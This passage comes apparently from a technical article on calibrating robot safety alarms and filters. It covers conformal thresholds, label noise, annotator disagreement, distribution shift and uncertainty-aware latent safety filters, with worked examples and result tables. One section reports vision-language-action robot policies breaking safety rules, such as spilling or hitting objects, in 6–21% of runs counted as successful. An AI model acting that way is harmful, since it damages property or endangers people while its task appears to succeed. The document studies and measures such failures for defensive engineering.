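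Suppose the network makes two mistakes on nine held-out violating images, with scores of −0.1 and −0.3. For a tolerated miss rate of 20%, η is the eighth smallest of the nine numbers, which is 0.1. If the network had made only one mistake, η would be zero, because the unadjusted constraint would already meet the target.

For the predicted motion, they compare the world model's predictions with the latent states that actually followed. Conformal prediction gives a limit on the error in one step. To keep the chance of a larger error anywhere in a ten-step plan at or below 10%, each step may exceed its limit with a probability of only 1%. A method from control theory called system level synthesis then calculates how far errors of this size could push the robot off its plan while a feedback controller corrects them. The result is a tube around the planned path. At each step k, the plan must satisfy

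danger score + η + τₖ ≤ 0

where τₖ is the most that a deviation within the tube could raise the danger score, according to a linear approximation. For example, with η = 0.1, a state that scores −0.5 is acceptable if τₖ is 0.3 but not if it is 0.45. The planner must also keep the tube inside the part of the latent space that resembles its calibration data.

The paper's main theorem covers only the motion error. Under its assumptions, the real latent states stay inside the tube with the chosen probability, but whether everything in the tube is safe depends on the learned constraint. The margin η limits how often that constraint accepts a random violating image, but a planner does not choose states at random. Suppose it considers 1,000 states, 500 of which violate the true constraint, and the learned constraint wrongly accepts 50 of those 500. The planner will choose those 50 if the shortest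 route to the goal goes through them.

The assumptions about motion may also be unreliable. The main text describes the calibration data as held out, but an appendix says they came from the expert runs used to train the models. If the same transitions were used for both training and calibration, the measured errors would probably be too small.

Nath and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on three tasks, with about 35 combinations of start and goal for each. One was the rope task. In the other two, one arm had to keep its second joint out of a forbidden range, and another had to move a cube without lifting its gripper above 9 centimetres. The table gives the share of runs that obeyed the true constraint. The latent safety filter follows the method of Nakamura and colleagues.

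| Task | No constraint | Latent safety filter | Learned constraint, no tube | Learned constraint and tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding arm | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube | 0% | 0% | 31% | 94% |
| Rope | 54% | 37% | 69% | 100% |

The last two columns differ only in whether the planner allowed for motion errors, so these errors probably caused most of the violations in the cube task. The tube made the planner safer and still let it complete its task. With the tube, the arms moved the rope safely to its goal in 89% of runs, compared with 61% without it. The researchers set the tolerated error in the motion calibration at 40% for the rope, so the perfect safety record is much better than the theorem guarantees.

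Planning around a learned region worked far better here than in Feldman and colleagues' drone test. One likely reason is how the unsafe examples were chosen. Nath and colleagues sampled violating positions from a rule they already knew, while the drone's flagged region came from 25 places where one controller had happened to crash, which left the corners unflagged. Engineers without such a rule are closer to the drone's situation, and for them a fallback towards recorded safe runs looks like the better choice.

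The tests are also small. Even 35 safe runs out of 35 are compatible with a violation rate of up to about 8% at 95% confidence, and the 33 out of 35 in the cube task with a rate of up to about 17%. The planner took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step, while the recorded runs contain 20 or 50 steps per second. The researchers moved a rope with two real arms, but they used the planner without the safety constraint for that test.

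## How accurate and consistent must the labels be?

The calculations for the shelf robot assume that the observer labelled all 200 runs correctly. But an observer can stop a safe run or let an unsafe one pass. The two mistakes shift the threshold in different directions, and a few of either can matter because the threshold depends on the lowest-scoring unsafe runs. With 39 runs labelled unsafe and a miss target of 5%, the engineers set the threshold at the second-lowest peak score among those 39 runs.

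### Safe runs labelled unsafe

Suppose 4 of the 39 runs labelled unsafe were really safe, and all four peaked lower than the 35 unsafe ones. The second-lowest peak then belongs to a safe run. If the four are typical safe runs, their peaks are like random draws from the peaks of all safe runs. Four random draws divide the safe runs into five groups of equal size on average, so two fifths of safe runs peak below the second-lowest draw and the rest set off the alarm:

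expected false alarm rate = 1 − 2/(4 + 1) = 60%

The standard deviation is 20 percentage points, so a single set of labels could easily give 40% or 80%. With correct labels, the engineers would have had 35 unsafe runs and set the threshold at the lowest peak among them, which is higher than the peaks of all four mislabelled runs. The mistake makes the alarm safer, since it now misses fewer than one unsafe run in 36 on average.

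Assuming that the four are typical is probably pessimistic. Observers are more likely to stop a safe run if it looks dangerous, and such a run probably scores higher than most safe runs. If all four scored high, the threshold would be the second-lowest of the 35 correct peaks, and the expected miss rate would be 2/36, or 5.6%, barely above the target.

Engineers are likely to notice this kind of error because they can count how many of the 161 safe runs reach the threshold. If the false alarm rate were near 60%, they would recheck the recordings of the lowest-scoring "unsafe" runs.

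### Unsafe runs that nobody flagged

Now suppose all 39 labels are right but the observer overlooked 4 more unsafe runs, which had the lowest peaks of all. There are really 43 unsafe runs, and the threshold is the sixth-lowest of their peaks instead of the second-lowest. If the 43 runs and the next unsafe run are exchangeable, then

expected miss rate = (2 + 4)/(43 + 1) ≈ 14%

The chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10% rises from 9% to 74%.

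This calculation assumes that the observer overlooks exactly the lowest-scoring runs. If the observer had overlooked four unsafe runs at random, the other 39 would still be a fair sample and the expected miss rate would stay at 5%. Which unsafe runs the observer overlooks therefore matters more than how many. But the runs the observer overlooks may also be the ones that score low. For example, if the robot scrapes a shelf on the side facing away from every camera, the observer sees nothing wrong and the danger score stays low.

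The usual checks would not reveal the mistake. The four runs count as safe and set off no alarm, so they make the false alarm rate look slightly better. Reviewing the highest-scoring safe runs would not find them either. The engineers could have a random sample of the safe runs rechecked, but a sample of 40 out of 161 would have only a 68% chance of including any of the four. Demonstrations in which an expert breaks the hidden limit cause the same problem for constraint inference.

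### When noise makes the alarm cautious

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) argue in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* that users can generally ignore wrong labels. They studied classifiers that return a set of possible labels, calibrated so that the set contains the true one with a chosen probability. One experiment used 10,000 photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on one person's label for each photograph, which differed from the majority label about 5% of the time, and tested against the majority label. The target was 90%, and the sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time.

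The sets became too cautious because the classifier usually assigns a low probability to a wrong label. Calibration then overestimates how often the classifier is wrong and enlarges the sets to compensate. The four safe runs labelled unsafe likewise make the shelf robot too cautious, because they make the score look worse at detecting danger than it is.

Einbinder and colleagues also found an exception in simulated data with ten classes and 5% wrong labels. Statistical coverage rose to around 94% when the mistakes were random, but fell when the mistakes turned the rarest class into the most common one. They consider this pattern realistic in medicine, where abnormal cases are rare and annotators may mark them as normal. Unsafe runs of a good controller are also rare. They also prove that for any label noise, some score makes statistical coverage fall.

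Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, derive how far noise moves the result in either direction. For an alarm, let G(h) be the share of truly unsafe runs that peak below the threshold h, and G̃(h) the share of runs labelled unsafe that do. Their theorem then becomes

expected miss rate ≤ ε + average of [G(h) − G̃(h)]

where the average is over the thresholds that different calibration sets would produce. The alarm misses too many unsafe runs if the labelled ones score higher than the true ones, and too few if they score lower.

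They also give two conditions under which noise can only make the alarm more cautious. Mistakes must depend on nothing about a run except whether it is truly safe, and safe runs must tend to score lower than unsafe ones. To see why, suppose a fraction f of the runs labelled unsafe are really safe, and let S(h) be the share of safe runs that peak below h. Then

G̃ = (1 − f)G + fS, so G − G̃ = −f(S − G)

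The difference is negative whenever safe runs are more likely than unsafe ones to peak below the threshold. Most useful scores meet this second condition. The four overlooked runs violate the first condition, because the observer missed them for the same reason that they scored low. Engineers who rely on label noise to make an alarm cautious would therefore have to check that their observer does not overlook the subtle failures.

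### What a correction needs to know

If the engineers know f, they can rearrange the same formula to estimate the true miss rate:

G = (G̃ − fS) / (1 − f)

Suppose a careful review shows that 10% of the runs labelled unsafe are really safe. At one threshold, 14% of the runs labelled unsafe and 95% of the safe runs peak too low to set off the alarm. The true miss rate is then (0.14 − 0.095)/0.9, or 5%. If the engineers aimed for a 5% miss rate without making this correction, they would lower the threshold until only 5% of the runs labelled unsafe peaked below it. By the same formula, at most half of the safe runs could then peak below the threshold, so at least half would cause false alarms.

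Sesia and colleagues generalise this subtraction to any number of classes. Their method needs a table giving, for each assigned label, the share of cases that truly belong to each class, or at least a reliable range for every entry. The table must also be invertible, which rules out labels that are no better than chance.

Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, use a table in the other direction, from true labels to assigned ones. In the simplest case, they need only the probability that a random label has replaced the true one. Their guarantee includes an allowance for sampling error, which is about 13 percentage points with a 10% chance of replacement, 95% confidence and 200 labelled examples. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 1,300 examples. They report that the allowance was unnecessarily large in their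 experiments, but a team with 39 unsafe runs could not use the guarantee for a 5% target.

Both methods assume that the mistakes depend only on the true class, so they cannot correct for an observer who overlooks the low-scoring failures. A worst-case correction avoids this assumption. It adjusts the target error rate by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Einbinder and colleagues propose this correction, but their printed formula adds the distance when it must be subtracted to keep the guarantee.

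If an observer overlooks 4 unsafe runs in every 43, the distance between the recorded and the true unsafe runs is 4/43, or 9.3 percentage points. This exceeds the 5% target, so only an alarm that always goes off is guaranteed to meet it. Without correction, the worst-case miss rate is 5% plus 9.3%, or 14.3%. This is close to the 14% calculated for the four overlooked runs, so an observer who misses the lowest-scoring runs comes very close to the worst case.

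Recalibrating continuously does not average out labelling mistakes either. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (Xi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a threshold that moves after every new label, much like the moving correction in ACoFi. The researchers replaced 15% of the labels in a large image collection with random ones and aimed for prediction sets that contain the true label 90% of the time. Coverage missed that target by 8.4 percentage points, and the sets contained 171 labels on average. Correcting for the known noise rate reduced the error to 0.2 points and the average set to 13 labels. In their analysis, random noise makes small sets too cautious, but when the classifier is poor and the sets are very large, it can make them miss the true label too often.

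### When the observer steps in

Two observers can agree that a run is unsafe and still produce different thresholds by stopping it at different times. Suppose the danger score rises from 0.50 to 0.70 over two seconds as the robot approaches a shelf. An observer who stops the run after one second records a peak of about 0.60, and one who waits another second records 0.70. Two unusually early stops among the 39 unsafe runs could lower the threshold for every future run.

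Annotators can stop a flight early on purpose. In Feldman and colleagues' test with a real drone, the annotator stopped flights before they reached the obstacles, so the flagged region extended outwards from the fronts of the obstacles. A cautious observer therefore adds a margin without specifying its width, although the margin will vary with the observer's attention and reaction time.

A late stop has the opposite effect. If a robot moves at 1 metre per second and the observer reacts a quarter of a second late, the robot travels another 25 centimetres before the recording ends. If the observer waits for contact, the score may jump at that moment and leave a recorded peak far above any earlier score. An alarm calibrated on such peaks can meet its 5% miss target by going off on impact. If every run has the same delay, engineers can move the labels back by a fixed number of steps and recalculate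 the peaks, but they cannot do this if the delay varies and nobody recorded it.

Stopping a run early also hides what would have happened next. The annotator of the gate flights stopped any drone that seemed unlikely to make it through, and some of those drones might have recovered. In a simulator, engineers could restart each stopped run from its last state and count how many end in a crash. Runs that recover would be candidates for relabelling, unless the observer stopped them because they came uncomfortably close to a person, since a safe ending would not show that such a label was wrong.

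### When observers disagree

If two people label different runs, engineers cannot directly count how often they agree. Feldman and colleagues propose a check that uses the nearest-neighbour regions around each person's error states:

1. Build one flagged region from the first person's labels and another from the second person's, with the same miss target.
2. Count how many of each person's error states lie inside the other's region.
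3. If both shares are close to the intended catch rate, pool the labels. Otherwise, keep both regions and raise an alarm whenever the robot enters either one.

For example, suppose one observer stopped 20 of the shelf runs and another stopped 19, and the miss target is 10%. The first observer's region should contain about 17 of the second observer's 19 error states. If it contains only 11, the observers probably have different ideas of what is unsafe. But they might agree about which runs are unsafe and stop them at different moments, so the engineers should watch some recordings before concluding that the observers disagree.

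Keeping both regions meets the miss target for each observer but usually causes more false alarms. Each threshold is also set using fewer examples, so the strictest possible miss targets are 4.8% with 20 error states and 5% with 19, compared with 2.5% for the pooled 39.

Pooling labels from people who disagree can hide a high miss rate for one of them. Suppose a lenient observer supplied 30 of the 39 labels and a strict one supplied the other 9. If the pooled miss rate were 5% and all the misses fell among the strict observer's labels, the alarm would miss nearly 22% of the runs that observer considers unsafe, which matters when the strict observer is the person standing next to the robot.

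The check compares observers only with each other, so agreement is evidence that their labels are consistent but not that they are accurate. For example, if both observers fail to notice when the robot scrapes the far side of a shelf, they will agree and the engineers will pool their labels.

### Trained and untrained annotators

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, measured how consistently people judge the safety of planned driving. They showed five annotators 151 difficult road scenes, each with the path a human expert drove and the path a planning program proposed. They asked whether the program's path added any danger that the expert's did not, and the annotators could answer yes, no or not sure.

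Three of the annotators were researchers on the project. Their answers had an overlap rate of 79% and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. The two annotators who were not researchers were less consistent. Sun and colleagues report that these two struggled to reconstruct a car's motion from a line drawn on an image, and therefore struggled to predict where it might lead. People who label robot runs may have the same difficulty if they see still images instead of video.

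These results probably show better agreement than an ordinary labelling project would get, because the researchers knew the purpose of the study and had already removed scenes whose future was obviously uncertain. The comparison of annotators also left out scenes marked "not sure". Even so, the three researchers disagreed about a substantial share of the scenes, so an engineer should not expect one annotator's labels to be final.

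The labels also depend on what annotators are asked. In an earlier scoring system for the same collection, people rated paths on a numerical scale. The new annotators found added danger in 40% of the paths with the highest ratings. Sun and colleagues prefer the direct comparison because a single number doesn't record the reason for the judgement and varies too much between scenes and planners.

Allowing "not sure" is sensible, but the threshold depends on how engineers then treat those runs. If they drop them from the calibration set, they may remove the subtle unsafe runs that score low. Dropping four such runs would have the same effect as overlooking them, an expected miss rate of about 14%. Counting every uncertain run as unsafe could instead lower the threshold into the range where safe runs score. Sun and colleagues send uncertain cases to human reviewers for a final decision. A team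 without reviewers could calibrate once without the uncertain runs and once counting them as unsafe. A large gap between the two thresholds would show that the uncertain runs need more work.

Human labels are still needed when an AI model does the annotating. In the same study, ChatGPT 5.4-Mini, which was not trained on the human labels, identified only 8% of the dangerous paths and would have labelled the rest as safe, although every path it flagged was dangerous. A smaller model, Qwen3.5 4B, identified all of the dangerous paths after training on the human labels, and three quarters of its warnings were correct. That test had no more than about 15 scenes.

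### Labels from written rules

If engineers can write a safety rule down, a program can apply it the same way to every run. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated household tasks in which a robot might spill, tip or hit something, or do things in the wrong order. It expresses each rule in a form of temporal logic. Some rules require a condition to hold throughout the run, and others forbid one event until another has happened.

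A program turns each rule into an automaton, which has a fixed list of states and a table of the moves between them. At every step, the simulator supplies facts such as whether two objects are touching, and the automaton changes state accordingly. A violation sends it to a state it can never leave, so the program records exactly when the run became unsafe and which rule it broke, with no reaction delay and no disagreement between annotators.

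Peng and colleagues used these labels to produce 8,000 demonstrations, 40 for each of 200 tasks, and kept only runs that completed the task without breaking a rule. They also tested several vision-language-action models in more than 23,000 runs. Between 6% and 21% of the successful runs broke a safety rule.

That range shows how risky it is to treat success as a safety label. Suppose engineers calibrate an alarm on 100 successful runs with a 5% limit on false alarms, and the 10 runs with the highest peaks contained accidents. The threshold is the 96th-lowest peak, which is the sixth-lowest of the 10 accident peaks. The alarm then has a 6/11 chance, or about 55%, of missing the next accident of that kind.

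A "safe" label can also mean that the robot did nothing. Before further training, the models appeared safe in 78–83% of runs, but they broke a rule in 30–54% of the runs in which they engaged with an object. Idle runs make poor calibration data because they lower the measured false alarm rate. If an alarm goes off in 16 of 161 safe runs, the false alarm rate is about 10%. But if the robot stood still in 80 of those runs without setting off the alarm, the rate in the other 81 is about 20%.

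Labels from written rules depend on the judgement of whoever wrote the rules. A rule against tipping a cup will label a run safe even if the robot crushes the cup, and it will repeat that error every time. Applying the rules automatically also requires the exact positions and contacts that a simulator provides. Peng and colleagues scored the same rules on a real arm and found only partial agreement with the simulated results. Automatic labels are still better for hazards that engineers can define, because people can read the rule and correct it once instead of relabelling every run. Observers are needed for personal limits and for hazards nobody has written down.

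### Labels for what the robot cannot sense

Even a perfectly accurate label can describe something the robot cannot sense. Kim and colleagues distinguish two forms of this problem. In an estimation gap, the robot's observations do not show whether the current state is unsafe. In a prediction gap, they show a failure only once it has happened.

The wax task has an estimation gap because an ordinary camera sometimes shows that the wax has melted but not how hot it is. The researchers recorded 180 runs in which an operator moved the pan up and down. For the rice task, which has a prediction gap, they recorded 650 tilting and pouring movements, half with an empty bottle, and labelled a run unsafe once more than five grains had visibly spilled.

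To detect estimation gaps, Kim and colleagues measured how much of the uncertainty about the label an observation removes:

share of uncertainty removed = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

Here Y is the safety label and X the observation. H(Y) is the entropy of the label, a measure of how uncertain it is, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left after seeing X. The share is 0 if the observation reveals nothing about the label and 1 if it settles it. They estimated a lower limit for this share by training a simple classifier on each kind of observation:

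| Observation | Wax: accuracy | Wax: uncertainty removed | Rice: accuracy | Rice: uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | 87% | 22% | 99.4% | 96% |
| Thermal camera (wax) or touch sensor (rice) | 97% | 80% | 84% | 22% |
| Both sensors | 98% | 85% | 99.5% | 97% |

The 87% accuracy for the wax is weak evidence that the classifier could recognise unsafe moments, because most recorded moments were safe and a classifier could score well by nearly always answering "safe". The 22% figure shows how little the ordinary camera revealed. The wax test had only 40 recordings, 4 of which were used for the final evaluation, so the values are rough. The measure also does not reveal the problem with the rice, because it concerns only the present label, and a visible spill is easy to recognise.

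The estimation gap also affected the three wax filters that shared a hand-picked threshold. Each filter had 20 trials:

| Filter | Trials in which it lifted the pan | Standard deviation of wax brightness at intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera only | 15% | 0.30 |
| Ordinary and thermal cameras | 100% | 0.07 |
| Ordinary camera, trained to predict thermal images | 100% | 0.21 |

The camera-only filter's 85% failure rate comes partly from its world model, which had learned little about how lifting affects temperature. Predicting 16 steps ahead, the camera-only model wrongly predicted overheating in 15% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with both cameras. In one recorded run, it predicted that lifting the pan would overheat the wax. Training on such predictions does little to teach a fallback controller to lift the pan.

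The third filter's fallback controller learned that lifting the pan helps by predicting thermal images during training, but the filter did not learn reliably when to step in. The brightness of the wax when the filter stepped in varied about three times as much as it did with a thermal camera. Extra sensor data during training can therefore teach a robot how to respond to a hidden danger without enabling it to detect that danger.

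Kim and colleagues showed in simulation how badly a filter can fail in this situation. A vehicle heated up inside a hot zone but looked burnt in the ordinary camera image only after it left. The camera-only filter learned to stop the vehicle inside the zone, where it overheated without ever looking burnt. With thermal images, the filter learned to drive the vehicle out in time.

For the rice, the researchers calibrated each world model's threshold by setting it at the sixth-lowest of the spill probabilities the model had predicted just before the 50 calibration spills. This gives an expected miss rate of 6/51, or 11.8%.

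Calibration kept spills to 14% with either set of sensors, but the camera-only robot achieved this only by also avoiding most harmless pours. It poured from an empty bottle in 18% of 50 trials, compared with 60% for the robot with touch sensing. The 95% confidence intervals, 9–32% and 45–73%, do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

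## Which situations must the examples cover?

The shelf robot's expected miss rate of 5% applies to its next unsafe run only if that run is exchangeable with the 39 on record. The engineers cannot confirm this from the recordings, because it concerns a run that has not happened yet, but they can compare the conditions in service with the conditions when the observer watched the robot.

### The same robot in the same aisles

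Feldman and colleagues assume that the controller, the robot's physics and the unsafe set stay the same. They also assume that every run starts from the same range of conditions and ends by the same rules. It is easy to break any of these without noticing:

- **Starting conditions.** The recorded runs all began at the loading dock, but in service people also restart the robot halfway down an aisle, with a shelf already close by.
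- **Surroundings.** Somebody moves a shelf. If the danger score depends on the robot's position on a map, it now warns of empty floor and knows nothing about the shelf's new place.
- **Stopping rules.** The recorded runs ended after one minute, but the robot now drives for ten. A longer run gives the score more chances to reach the threshold, so false alarms rise, and it can end in failures that take more than a minute to develop.

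Some changes do not affect the miss rate, because it does not depend on how often runs become unsafe. If a slippery floor doubled the share of unsafe runs but the robot still hit the same shelves in the same way, the expected miss rate would stay at 5%, although failures without warning would double to about 2% of all runs. Feldman and colleagues make a similar point about a drone that starts further from the obstacles but may still hit them in much the same way.

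### A blind spot inside a good average

Suppose one in twenty of the shelf robot's failures is a collision with a glass door, and these collisions barely affect the danger score. An alarm that misses all of them but catches every other failure has a miss rate of 5%, so it meets its target even though it gives no protection against hitting glass doors.

The target does limit how badly the alarm can do on a common kind of failure. If a kind makes up a share w of all failures, and the alarm misses a share m of that kind, those misses alone contribute wm to the overall miss rate. On average over calibration sets, this cannot exceed the target ε, so

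expected miss rate for that kind ≤ ε/w

With a 5% target, the limit is 10% for a kind that makes up half of all failures and 25% for one that makes up a fifth. The limit for the glass doors is 100%, so the target does not constrain them.

Engineers can calibrate each kind of failure separately and sound the alarm when the score reaches the lowest of the thresholds. This meets the target for every kind, but each kind needs its own examples. For a 5% target, the engineers need 19 examples of collisions with glass doors. If these make up one in twenty failures, the engineers would have to record about 380 unsafe runs, out of nearly 2,000 runs in all. It would be quicker to set up runs near glass doors on purpose, ideally in a simulator.

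### A kind of failure the examples lack

A type of failure that makes up 5% of all failures has a 14% chance of not appearing among 39 unsafe runs (0.95³⁹). The conformal guarantee already accounts for this chance, because it averages over all the sets of 39 runs that the engineers might have recorded. It does not account for failures that none of those sets could have included, such as a collision with the warehouse's first glass door if the door is installed after calibration.

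Let q be the share of future failures that are of the new kind. In the worst case the alarm misses all of these. It still misses at most a share ε of the familiar ones on average, so the expected miss rate can reach

(1 − q)ε + q

For ε = 5%:

| Share of failures that are new | Expected miss rate, at worst |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 5% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 14.5% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 50% | 52.5% |

A stricter target hardly helps. With q = 20%, reducing ε from 5% to 1% lowers the worst case only from 24% to 20.8%.

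If the shelf robot had ten extra collisions in every 200 runs, about a fifth of its failures would be new, and failures without warning would rise from about 2 to about 12 per 200 runs.

### A bound for any change in the failures

Conditions can also change in less clear-cut ways. The aisles may become a little narrower, so that every kind of failure looks slightly different. The total variation distance d, which set the worst case for wrong labels, can also measure how far the new failures differ from the old ones. The probability of any event, including a miss, differs by at most d between the two. For any threshold the engineers might have set,

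P(miss, new failures) ≤ P(miss, old failures) + d

Averaged over calibration sets, the first term on the right is at most ε, so the expected miss rate on the new failures is at most ε + d. This argument requires only that the new run be independent of the calibration runs. In the glass-door example, d is at most q, so the bound is 25%, just above the 24% calculated directly.

Feldman and colleagues give a looser bound, in which the expected miss rate is at most

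ε + (N/(N + 1)) × (2d − d²)

With N = 39 and d = 0.2, this comes to 40%. The formula comes from a general result on conformal prediction without exchangeability. The proof of that result swaps the new case with one of the old ones, which puts two cases in the wrong place instead of one and so gives 2d − d². The simpler argument avoids the swap because all the calibration failures come from one distribution.

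The inequality in their theorem is also printed the wrong way round. As printed, it puts an upper limit on the probability of flagging a new error state, which would be useless as a guarantee. With d = 0, it would cap that probability at 1 − ε, although their main theorem puts it at 1 − ε or higher. The proof derives a lower limit, which is clearly what they meant.

Both bounds are limited in practice because nobody knows d before the new failures happen. Engineers can calculate the effect of a 10% or 20% change, but they have to guess which figure applies.

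### Changed proportions and absent obstacles

When the kinds of failure stay the same and only their proportions change, d is at most half the sum of the absolute changes in their shares. Feldman and colleagues prove this and test it on the simulated drone from their warning experiments, with its four unseen obstacles. The drone tends to hit obstacles in the half of the room where it starts, upper or lower, so the researchers could change the mix of collisions by changing where the flights began.

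They built three warning systems, each from 25 collisions, with a 5% miss target. For the first, every flight started in the lower half. For the second, 25% of flights started in the upper half, and for the third, 50% did. They then tested each system on five mixes of starting points, from none in the upper half to all of them, with 100 test flights per mix and ten repetitions.

The two systems built from both kinds of collision kept their miss rates near 5% whatever the mix of starts. The system built without any upper collisions missed more failures as upper starts became more common, and its miss rate came fairly close to the theoretical bound.

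For the systems with both kinds of collision, the bound ε + d was far too pessimistic. If upper collisions made up a quarter of the recorded collisions and all of the new ones, d could be as high as 0.75, which would make the bound 80%. The limit for a single kind is much closer to what happened. If a quarter of the recorded collisions are upper ones, the expected miss rate for upper collisions is at most 5%/0.25, or 20%, and no mix of the two kinds can have a higher expected miss rate. A quarter of 25 collisions is only about six, so even a few examples of a kind can be far more useful than none.

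This is good evidence that engineers should worry more about leaving out a kind of failure than about getting the proportions right. But it comes from one room with two kinds of collision, and an engineer in a real warehouse has no list of the kinds of failure to check against.

Leaving details out of the state makes a warning system less sensitive to change. For example, a score that uses only the drone's position will not respond to a change in its speed. Feldman and colleagues show that discarding details this way never increases d. It can cause more false alarms, though, if those details helped to tell safe flights from unsafe ones. Feldman and colleagues also suggest describing obstacles from the drone's point of view instead of by their place on a map. The system could then learn that flying under any table is unsafe, not just under the table in the recordings.

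Failures in service can reveal a change that nobody predicted. Feldman and colleagues propose checking the p-value of each new error state, which is low when the state is unlike the recorded failures. For the shelf robot, engineers could simply count the failures that occur without an alarm. If nothing has changed, the chance of three or more among the next five failures is only about 0.3%, so engineers who see this happen should stop relying on the threshold. However, this check detects the change only after at least three failures have occurred without warning.

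### Rehearsing the changes

Engineers can instead try to record the changes in advance. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) do this in *SAFECAST* for the kind of monitor used in *SAFE*, whose threshold comes from successful runs. They add objects to the scene or reword the instruction without changing the task, for example from "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" to "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". They then rerun the robot under the changed conditions and label the new runs as successes or failures.

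The new runs can help to train the score, to calibrate the threshold, or both. The researchers tested all three options in simulation and on a real arm. The real tests included bigger changes than the rehearsals, such as new tasks, different lighting and different starting positions. They measured F1, which combines the share of failures that the monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are genuine, and is 1 for a perfect monitor. The figures are averages over false alarm targets from 10% to 90%:

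| Monitor | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| *SAFE*, no changed runs | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Changed runs in training | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Changed runs in calibration | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Changed runs in both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The rehearsals helped in every column, but the first row shows that on the real arm with π0, a monitor that predicted failure every time scored 0.73, well above every trained monitor at every target tested. Such a monitor would be useless in practice, and it scored well here because about 58% of the test runs failed (the failure rate at which constant alarms give an F1 of 0.73).

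At a 10% false alarm target, the monitor with changed runs in both stages had an F1 of 0.30 on the same robot. Since 58% of runs failed, this F1 means the monitor caught between 18% and 31% of failures, depending on how many false alarms it gave. The same calculation gives 9% to 16% for the monitor without changed runs. Adding them roughly doubled the share of failures caught, but the monitor still missed most failures.

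Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a figure they call ROC-AUC, which rose in every setting when they used the changed runs in both stages. Unlike the usual AUC, it measures the area under only the part of the curve that their thresholds reach, so a monitor that always predicts failure gets zero. Their values of 0.38 to 0.80 are therefore not comparable with the percentages reported for *SAFE*.

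Adding changed runs to the calibration set but not the training set can make failure detection worse. With false alarm targets of 2% and 5%, it lowered F1 in all four settings. A likely reason is that successful runs in cluttered scenes score higher than ordinary ones, so the threshold must be raised to avoid interrupting them, and more failures are then missed. Training the score on similar runs should reduce this effect, because clutter alone would then raise the score less.

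More variety did not always help either. When the researchers added other changes, such as different lighting and table textures, the monitors generally did worse than with only extra objects and reworded instructions. A score trained entirely in simulation and calibrated on changed runs of the real arm had an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real runs. Simulated runs can apparently make up for some of the shortage of real ones.

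Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that none of this restores the conformal guarantee. The changed runs are a guess at what the robot will meet, and the guarantee would hold only if they included the same changes the robot meets, in the same proportions.

### A second threshold for unfamiliar situations

A different approach is to have the robot detect when it is in a situation its data doesn't cover. This matters most for filters that rely on a world model, since such models can wrongly predict that the robot will be safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, gives an example with a simulated car. None of the recordings showed the car entering one forbidden region. When the world model predicted what would happen there, the car in its predicted images jumped to a safe place.

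The predicted image looked perfectly normal, so checking whether it resembled the training data would not have revealed the mistake. Seo and colleagues instead check whether the data support the prediction itself. They train several networks, each from a different random starting point, to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each network returns a bell curve of possible outcomes. The measure of unfamiliarity is

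u = entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

If the networks all return the same wide bell curve, u is zero even though the outcome is uncertain. If each returns a narrow curve in a different place, u is large. The networks had similar examples to learn from in the first case and probably lacked them in the second. Subtracting the average keeps the filter from mistaking ordinary randomness, such as a block that may slide either way, for an unfamiliar situation.

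The program sets the threshold for u using held-out runs of the familiar kind. For each run, it finds the value that u stays below in all but a small fraction a of the steps. It then applies the conformal rule to these values. With probability at least 1 − α, u will exceed the threshold in at most a fraction a of the steps of a new familiar run.

This limits how often the filter classifies familiar situations as unfamiliar, but not how often it makes the more dangerous error of classifying unfamiliar situations as familiar, because the calibration set contains no unfamiliar runs. If all the networks made the same wrong prediction, u would be low and the threshold would have no effect. The guarantee also still allows false alarms within a run. If a is 5% and a run has 100 steps, five steps can exceed the threshold and the run still counts as meeting the guarantee.

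Seo and colleagues add the second threshold to the reachability method that Nakamura and colleagues use for their value function. A state now counts as a failure if the classifier labels it as one or if u exceeds its threshold. The rest of the method is unchanged, so the fallback controller steers away from both kinds of state.

They first tested this on the simulated car with 1,000 safe runs and no examples of failure. The filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones, but these results depended heavily on the threshold. When they raised it by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43% of unsafe states, and when they lowered it by the same amount, it wrongly flagged 15% of safe ones. Calibration on familiar runs found a good threshold here, but the calculation doesn't guarantee one. The unfamiliar region happened to be the dangerous one, and its values of u happened to fall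 just above the familiar range.

In a harder simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model had 3,000 recorded runs to learn from, including failures. The table shows the results from 1,000 random starting positions. The third row uses u, and the last row uses a simpler measure that does not subtract ordinary randomness:

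| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and u | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and simpler measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

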